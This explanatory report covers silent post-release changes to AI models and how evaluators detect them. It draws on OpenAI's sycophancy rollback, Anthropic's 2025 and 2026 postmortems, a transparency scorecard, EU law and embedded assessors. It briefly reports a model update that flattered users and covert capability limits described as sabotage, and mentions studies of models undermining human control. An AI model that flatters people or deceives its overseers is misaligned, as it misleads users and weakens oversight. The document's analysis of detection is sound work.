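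The A/B test had a comparison group using the old version at the same time, which evaluators lacked in many of the earlier cases. But it compared the groups on user approval, a poor measure because it can rise while the advice gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people who want to quit their jobs ask whether they should, and quitting would be a mistake for 700 of them. The old version advises those 700 against it and encourages the other 300. The new version encourages everyone. If 80% of people approve of an answer that agrees with them and 50% approve of one that doesn't, approval rises from 59% to 80% while the share of people who get good advice falls from 100% to 30%.

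OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of rating it used in the test. Higher approval showed that the training had worked, but was weak evidence that the answers were better. As with performativity, the system could influence the outcome used to judge it.

Timing made this worse, because people usually rate an answer before they find out whether the advice was good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following bad advice, but less when someone enjoys flattery for months and never learns that it was wrong. Evaluators could test for flattery more directly, without relying on anyone's approval, by submitting each business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and counting how often the model's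 verdict changes.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details of the changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

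Neither post includes a figure for how often the model flattered people before or after the update, so readers outside OpenAI cannot tell from them how large the change was or whether the restored version was much better. The evidence that the model became more sycophantic is still good, since users and OpenAI agreed that it had and the company withdrew the update.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

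Claude's decline in August and September 2025 took much longer to explain. Anthropic had not released a worse model. It had three separate faults in the systems that run its models, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). (A postmortem is a report on what went wrong in an incident and why.)

| Fault | When it began | First fix | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
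| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model take in up to a million tokens at once. At first, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to these servers by mistake. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and the problem grew. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

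About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share of all requests that were misrouted could be much lower, because each person sends many. Some of these users may also have been affected more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too.

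Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and 1% of all messages go to the wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about 63% of people get at least one, usually one or two. If the errors come in runs of 20, at most 5% of people get any, but at least a fifth of those people's messages go wrong. The same 1% error rate could therefore be a minor nuisance for most users or a serious problem for a few.

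This fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Developers using Sonnet 4 through different services could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it had become worse.

The corrupted output came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error.

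The compiler fault was harder to find. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. Before choosing each token, Claude's servers narrow the options to the most likely ones, which together typically account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens. Its errors were supposed to affect only unlikely tokens, but under certain conditions the fault could make it drop the most likely one. If "Paris" has a 97% probability of being the next word and is dropped, the model has to pick from the remaining options.

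Engineers had accidentally hidden this fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a related one, in which parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the hidden fault. It appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result, so a prompt might fail once and then work when an engineer tried it again.

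### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation when the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month.

At the time, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it released changes to small "canary" groups first. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token breaks a program, for instance, the model may run the program, get an error and fix the code. A test that grades only the final program would count this as a success, although a user would have waited longer and seen a strange mistake.

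Averaging also obscured the problem. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by only 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, a change that takes thousands of test questions to detect reliably. A test that bypassed the live routing system would not include any misrouted requests.

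Anthropic had no good way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately suspect that day's server change because it seemed routine. The other two faults were causing different symptoms in other models at the same time, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the requests that had failed. The conversations they could read were not a representative sample, because they came mostly from people who noticed a problem and chose to report it. Giving engineers access to every conversation would have made the faults easier to find, but it would have greatly reduced the privacy of millions of people. Anthropic instead promised better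 tools for investigating the conversations that users do submit.

Anthropic also had trouble telling when the incident was over. On September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, listed two faults and described both as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the second had also affected Opus 3. The fix for misrouting didn't reach all of its own servers until September 16, or Amazon's service until September 18.

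Many users had suspected Anthropic of secretly lowering quality when demand was high. The company denied ever doing this and said the faults alone were to blame. The technical details fit its explanation, since inserting Thai words into English answers would not save money, but they don't rule out other changes during the same weeks. The complaints were good evidence of a problem but gave little evidence of its cause.

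Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters. One programmer, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known answer. The criticism is reasonable, because comparing the approximate method's list of likely tokens with an exact list would reveal an error much more clearly than a few extra wrong answers on a benchmark would. The fault was intermittent, so the comparison would still have to cover the conditions that triggered it. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

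### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

About six months later, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the software around the model. Neither the model's weights nor the API had changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anyone who tested the model through the API would therefore have found no decline.

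Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates:

| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep responses short | April 16 | April 20 |

The effort setting controls how long the model works through a problem before it responds. On high, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks. The company therefore knew about this decline but misjudged how much users would mind. It explained the lower default in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. They may have been satisfied, or they may never have thought about the setting.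 After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

Anthropic intended the second change to make resuming old sessions cheaper and faster. While someone is working, the servers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so they don't have to process all of it again for each message. The copy expires after a break. When someone returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once to shorten the conversation. Because of a programming error, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn and left only the most recent block.

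Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks Claude to fix a payment program. Claude works out that it must not edit a certain file because the company's tax software depends on it. A few turns later, that reasoning has been deleted from the conversation, and Claude edits the file. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the servers couldn't reuse their processed copy of it. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

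The third change was a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at length. Anthropic had seen no decline in several weeks of internal testing.

### How separate changes looked like a general decline

The changes affected different people at different times. Here are four hypothetical users, all with up-to-date software.

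| User | March 4–25 | March 26–April 6 | April 7–9 | April 10–15 | April 16–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Less effort | Less effort | Normal | Normal | Short answers |
| Default effort, long breaks | Less effort | Less effort, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Short answers |
| Chose high effort, long breaks | Normal | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Short answers |
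| API only | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

If these people compared their experiences in late March, they would disagree about when the decline began, what it looked like and whether it existed. Together, their complaints would suggest a vague loss of quality. Sorting them by effort setting, length of break and software version would separate the causes, but someone would first have to suspect that these factors mattered.

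Even this table oversimplifies what happened. A change to how Claude Code displays its reasoning suppressed the deletion fault in most command-line sessions, so many people who took long breaks would not have seen it. Complaints also continue after a fix. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered them on April 14, when none of the three changes was active in the latest version. Some users may have been describing earlier weeks or running old software. Others may have had a problem that Anthropic never found, or an ordinary run of bad answers.

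Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but couldn't reproduce them at first. Many of its staff used an internal build of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the public version. An experiment in how the internal servers queued messages made the deletion fault harder to reproduce, and the display change hid it from staff who tested the public version. The fault also got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It began only after an hour's break, so a ten-minute test could not trigger it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

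Using your own product is a good way to notice problems, but staff don't represent customers well if they run different software. They may also use the product differently, for example by keeping to short tasks or choosing a high effort setting.

### Finding the harmful line

Anthropic found the effect of the length limit through ablation, removing individual lines from the system prompt and measuring what changed. It ran a broader set of tests than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company then removed the limit.

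Ablation keeps the model the same and changes only the prompt, so it gives better evidence than comparing users' results before and after April 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 that same day, and a programmer who got worse results on April 17 couldn't know whether the model or the prompt was the cause.

The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic didn't publish the number of questions in the test or the number of other tests that showed no drop. If it ran many tests, one could show a drop by chance, although this is less likely for two models at once. The 3% drop was on one test, so it doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code was in ordinary work.

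Anthropic wrote that the instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, which makes the choice of comparison important. Suppose two lines, A and B, can interact in either of these ways:

| Lines in the prompt | Accuracy if only the combination is harmful | Accuracy if either line is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| A only | 80% | 77% |
| B only | 80% | 77% |
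| A and B | 77% | 77% |

In the middle column, testing A and B separately before release shows no harm, but removing either from the full prompt raises accuracy to 80%. In the right-hand column, testing each line separately before release reveals the harm, but removing only one from the full prompt doesn't raise accuracy because the other still causes the harm. A careful evaluator would run both kinds of test and also test the prompt with both lines removed. With 30 lines there are 435 pairs, too many to run a large test of every combination for each release.

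### What outside measurements added

The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo examined 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions and found that the model, which used to read files before changing them, had begun editing them sooner. The saved sessions gave Laurenzo a baseline that most users lacked.

The shift is consistent with a model that had less time to reason and kept losing its earlier reasoning. But the projects may also have changed over the period, and the sessions don't represent all users. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Laurenzo concluded that Claude couldn't be trusted with complex engineering. A change in working style can't establish that, and the analysis is better evidence of a decline in those sessions than of the product's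 overall quality.

A weaker figure appears in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), which reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks TrustedSec used or how it combined these measures. It is also not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of one prompt line on one test.

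Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is not evidence that Claude Code declined in March. OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in about 30% of tasks, which may be a good reason to prefer them but does not measure change over time.

After the postmortem, a Reddit user claimed that the length instructions were still in the system prompt. The user had written a script to counteract them and reported better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five problems at once, and the user didn't describe a controlled comparison, so the improvement may not have come from counteracting the length instructions.

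Anthropic's early responses made the complaints harder to settle. According to Nolan, the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible, then said that some changes were for users' benefit. Many users suspected the company of saving computing power. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the weights, but when Anthropic lowered the default effort, it knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed. Paying Claude Code customers have little reason to care whether worse results come from the weights or the effort setting.

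### Comparing the remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic emphasized tests on its live systems. These tests are well suited to finding misrouted requests because their questions pass through the same servers as customers' requests. Tests run through the API would have missed the 2026 changes, and a test could have found the deletion fault only if it left a session idle for an hour and then continued it.

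In 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, including removing individual lines to see what effect each one has. For changes that might reduce quality, it would add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

During a gradual rollout, the people still using the old version serve as a temporary hold-out group. Popular products soon collect enough data this way for a comparison. Choosing what to compare is harder, since nobody marks most real answers as right or wrong. OpenAI's small A/B test relied on users' approval, which led the company to release the flattering version of ChatGPT. For a coding tool, evaluators might do better to count how often people undo the model's edits or repeat a request.

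An overall average can also hide a fault that affects only sessions with a long break. To find such a fault, a company needs to examine those sessions separately, but an afternoon-long rollout may include very few of them.

Anthropic also promised to improve its automated code review. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the related code, it found the deletion fault, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew which changes were faulty. It also didn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on harmless changes, which matters because a reviewer could find every fault simply by objecting to every change.

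User reports helped reveal all three incidents, and Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users let it find the causes in 2026. Such an example is much more useful than a low rating because an engineer can run it on the old and new versions. The number of complaints can rise because of a news story or fall because unhappy customers have left. People who got flattering answers may not have complained at all.

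Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief at the software consultancy Digiterre, argues in a quote in LeadDev that developers need notices while a company is still investigating, before it knows the cause. Announcing every unconfirmed suspicion would cause needless alarm and probably prompt more complaints unrelated to the fault. But a notice in March might have led programmers to check their work more carefully or save examples. Instead, they waited seven weeks from the first change for a full explanation.

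### Whether the remedies worked

The 2026 decline shows that Anthropic's 2025 remedies were not enough to protect the whole product. It is a less clear test of whether those remedies worked as intended, because they were aimed at the servers and the new problems were in Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. If so, its checks on those systems may have improved since the previous summer, when it needed weeks to find faults there.

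Later incidents on the status page mostly concern failed requests, and fixing those quickly doesn't show that a company would notice a decline in quality. In January 2026, servers with mismatched settings received uneven shares of the traffic, and users of Opus 4.5 had errors and degraded service for about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that on November 27 the company deployed a fix for errors in that model six minutes after its first public notice. A computer can count the errors that failed requests produce, but a worse answer looks like any other until somebody judges it.

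Better testing also can't prevent a decline that a company intends. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had chosen those limits, so the remedy was to remove or disclose them. The episode gives users a reason to doubt general assurances that Anthropic never lowers quality on purpose.

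In advice to developers of AI agents, Anthropic warns that a team without evaluations is "flying blind" when users say an agent feels worse. Its own experience shows that a team with many evaluations can have the same problem. Neither company has published figures in these reports on how many bad changes its new checks have stopped, and the public can't see faults that never reach customers. But both companies know what went wrong in these incidents, so they could put the old faults back into a private copy of the system and report how many the new tests detect, and how often the tests report a fault when there is none.

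## Whether outsiders can tell which model was evaluated

AI companies often publish safety reports when they release a model, and customers and regulators use these reports as evidence about the product. The evidence is only relevant if the model the company tested is the one that answers customers now. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could verify this for nine companies that sell access to their own models, and found that they couldn't for any of them. They also scored seven hosting services, which run models for customers.

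They sort changes after release into three layers:

- model: new weights from further training, or the same weights stored less precisely
- system: the parts around the model, such as the system prompt, safety filters, search tools and the rules for sending requests to different models
- surface: differences between a company's chatbot and its API, or a switch to another model during a conversation

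The changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 did not alter the model's weights, so a disclosure rule that covered only weights would not have applied to any of them.

### The scorecard

The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups, which cover version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety evaluations and live models, reproducible results, and support for outside monitoring. One researcher answered the questions using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. If no company passed a question, the researcher searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

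The nine companies averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere got 22 but had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of identifiers that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
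| A full list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that customers get the model in the report | 0 of 9 |

An alias is a name that a company can point to different snapshots over time, so a customer who uses one gets new versions automatically. A customer who pins a snapshot keeps the same version until the company retires it.

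The total score depends little on whether outsiders can trace an evaluation. Three questions about notice periods and how long models stay available are worth up to nine points, while the question in the last row is worth one. A company could raise its score considerably by promising longer notice, without making its safety report any easier to check.

A coauthor checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies separately, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The scorecard also covers only what the public can see. A company with perfect internal records could fail the last question, and Meta's low score may partly reflect restricted access to its API. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. It also doesn't show how often a company makes silent updates. Measuring that takes repeated testing like that done by Chauvin's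 team.

### One name, many models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" through its API since May 2024. The company kept the name through ten documented releases over nineteen months while replacing the model behind it.

Suppose a shop tests deepseek-chat in June 2024 and finds that it answers 90% of customers' questions correctly. The shop repeats the test a year later and gets 82%. If it recorded only the name, the same model will seem to have got worse. If it also recorded the dates, it can check them against DeepSeek's release notes and see that it tested two different models. But unless the old model is still available to test again, the shop can't tell how much of the decline came from the model rather than from other changes, such as a new system prompt.

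DeepSeek announced these releases, so they don't count as silent updates under Abraham and Bucknall's own definition. The example is better evidence that an alias is a poor label for a test result. DeepSeek put out a new release about every two months, so a result for deepseek-chat would soon describe a model that customers were no longer using.

Aliases are common at other companies too. Google's documentation states that its automatically updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic's documentation warns that its aliases change over time. Aliases let customers get improvements without editing their software, but an evaluator should record the snapshot rather than the alias, if the company reveals it.

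### From a safety report to a live model

To trace an evaluation, an outsider needs a report that names the exact version tested, API access to that version, and enough detail about the method to repeat the test. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 doesn't name the exact version. It gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't link these names to the snapshots, so a customer can't tell which snapshot produced the results.

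Anthropic came closest to letting outsiders tell which model was evaluated. Since its Claude 4.6 models, each full identifier has referred to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic says in its Opus 4.7 report that it tested the final released version. But some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model customers use.

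Whether Anthropic fails the last question in the table depends on how strictly the question is read. The scoring notes require only that an outsider can connect the API model to a published evaluation, and Opus 4.7 arguably meets that standard. The main text requires proof that the API model is identical to the one evaluated, including its system prompt and filters. No company offers that proof, because the model name in an API response is only the company's claim.

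One hosting service, Replicate, identifies each deployed version by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one number in the model would produce a different hash. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version, although customers have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Replicate's host score is three of four points, the same as five other hosts, because a fixed identifier earns the same credit with or without a hash.

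Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to reduce the need to trust the provider. The provider commits to one model and then supplies a cryptographic proof that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the prototype's overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is far too much computation to prove every response, but a provider could prove a sample. If a proved response takes 70 to 95 times the usual computation, proving one in every thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the total. Customers would have to choose the sample after getting their responses, because otherwise the provider could use the promised model only for the sampled requests. A proof about the model alone also wouldn't reveal a changed safety filter.

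### Change logs, chatbots and hosts

Eight of the nine companies keep a public change log, but the logs cover launches and prices much better than changes in behavior. Only three or four companies describe changes to existing models' behavior (the paper gives both numbers), and two point out changes that affect safety.

Chatbots are harder to trace to a specific model than APIs are. None of the seven companies that offer both discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. A regulator who finds dangerous advice in a chatbot therefore can't assume that a business using the same company's API would get the same advice, or that an API test would reproduce it.

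The same model name can also mean different things on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI discloses how precisely it stores the numbers in each model, but the other six hosts don't. If a model does worse on one of those six, a customer can't easily tell whether lower precision is the reason.

Hosts may also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon listed it for another 143 days. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as an inconsistency, but it could help an evaluator who needs to rerun an old version.

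### Terms of service that discourage testing

Six of the nine companies have terms that could restrict independent tests, but only Cohere's explicitly prohibit using its service for benchmarking. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think a company could apply that restriction to benchmarking.

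In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But the two companies are direct competitors, and academic researchers have published many tests of these companies' models. The uncertainty probably matters most to small groups that can't afford a lawsuit.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. A ban on commercial purposes would exclude many business customers, who have some of the strongest reasons to check a model.

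### When an update should lead to a new evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall also want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
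| Component | A new system prompt, filter, search tool or routing rule | Log the change within a set time |

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to log its 25-word limit in Claude Code even though its tests had found no harm. A programmer who noticed worse results could then have looked for changes made that week. The logging requirement would have helped less with the misrouted requests of August 2025, because Anthropic didn't know about the fault. Only regular testing of the live service could have set off a drift trigger.

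Choosing the thresholds is the hard part, and Abraham and Bucknall leave it to later work. A company would also have to compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated. Otherwise small declines could add up unnoticed, as they could under an FDA change control plan with no fixed minimum.

Companies might also tune their models to keep responding similarly to the test prompts while other behavior changes. Changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret would help, but secret prompts make it harder for a company to predict whether an update will trigger a new evaluation.

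### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. General-purpose models include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data could give evaluators much of the evidence they lacked in the earlier cases, but the article doesn't require the provider to publish it.

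Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. As with the FDA's reports, a gradual fall in accuracy may never produce an identifiable incident.

The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It would not need a new assessment to retrain the software every month within limits described in the original one, but it would need one to sell the software for deciding which employees to dismiss. If an unplanned update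 makes the rankings slightly less accurate, it is unclear whether the company needs a new assessment, because the Act sets no numerical threshold and the provider makes the first judgment.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products.

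Many existing systems may stay outside the rules even then, because under the Act's transitional provisions, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the 2024 text set at August 2030.) A provider therefore has a reason to describe an update as minor, and without a record of versions, a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

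The duties on general-purpose models do apply in December 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

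A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet these duties, comes closest to specifying when an update needs a new evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter must revise their risk report if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include a material change in the model's capabilities due to further training or new tools. If a company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The code also requires companies to update the risk reports for their most capable models, usually every six months.

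Abraham and Bucknall's complaint that the rules leave "material" change largely undefined is a little too strong for the code, but no rule sets a measurable threshold for it. The Commission's guidelines do set one for a different situation, where a business modifies another company's model. The business generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A new system prompt requires no training, so it can't reach that threshold. The risk reports go to the AI Office, so even if a company follows the code perfectly, its customers may be unable to tell which model was evaluated.

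### The case against full disclosure

Companies have some good reasons not to reveal every change. If a provider announces that it has relaxed a filter against questions about explosives, people who want that information will know when to try again. Details of a model's training could also help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons the company can't publish everything relevant to safety.

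There are also many changes to report. A company that adjusts its prompts, filters and servers 20 times a day would publish about 7,300 notices a year if it announced every change. Few customers would read them, and important notices would be easy to miss.

These objections apply most strongly to publishing the content of each change. A notice that a safety filter changed on a certain day helps an attacker much less than the new settings would, and a hash can show that two versions differ without revealing either. To deal with the volume, a provider could publish a machine-readable log, which customers could search only when their own tests show a problem. Two of the nine companies already offer such a log, though these logs may not include every small change.

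The timing of a notice is harder to settle. If a provider is fixing a security flaw, even a brief notice might lead attackers to look for the flaw before every server has the fix. Delaying the notice by a few days would reduce this risk. The delay would matter little to an evaluator studying a decline over several months, but it would matter more to a customer whose software broke the morning of the change.

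### Assessors inside the companies

Another option is to show confidential information to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

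This improves on METR's earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive other data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

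METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The summary calls them "July 15th models", and a customer can't tell from that name alone which API identifier the finding applies to.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations in November 2026. Most of their work concerns models before release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examine whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and use inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers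 monitor and correct training.

A six-week review by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is probably the work most relevant to models already in use. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only for released models. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

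Critics told NPR that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

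Access to staff and their messages would be especially useful for studying updates. When complaints about Claude jumped in August 2025, the cause was a server change that engineers considered routine. An assessor who saw only formal safety reports would probably never have heard of the change. However, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers at least know that information is missing.

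In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that testing only the final version before release misses dangers that arise earlier in development. Such testing also can't cover changes made after release. None of the four assessments announced at OpenAI includes a check that customers get the same model that the company evaluated, but an assessor with enough access could do one. It could compare the company's release records with its safety report and publish a statement that they match, without revealing the weights or the filters. Customers would then have to trust the assessor instead of relying only on the company. The assessor would also have to repeat the check after each update, which would mean about every two months for an alias that changed as often as deepseek-chat.
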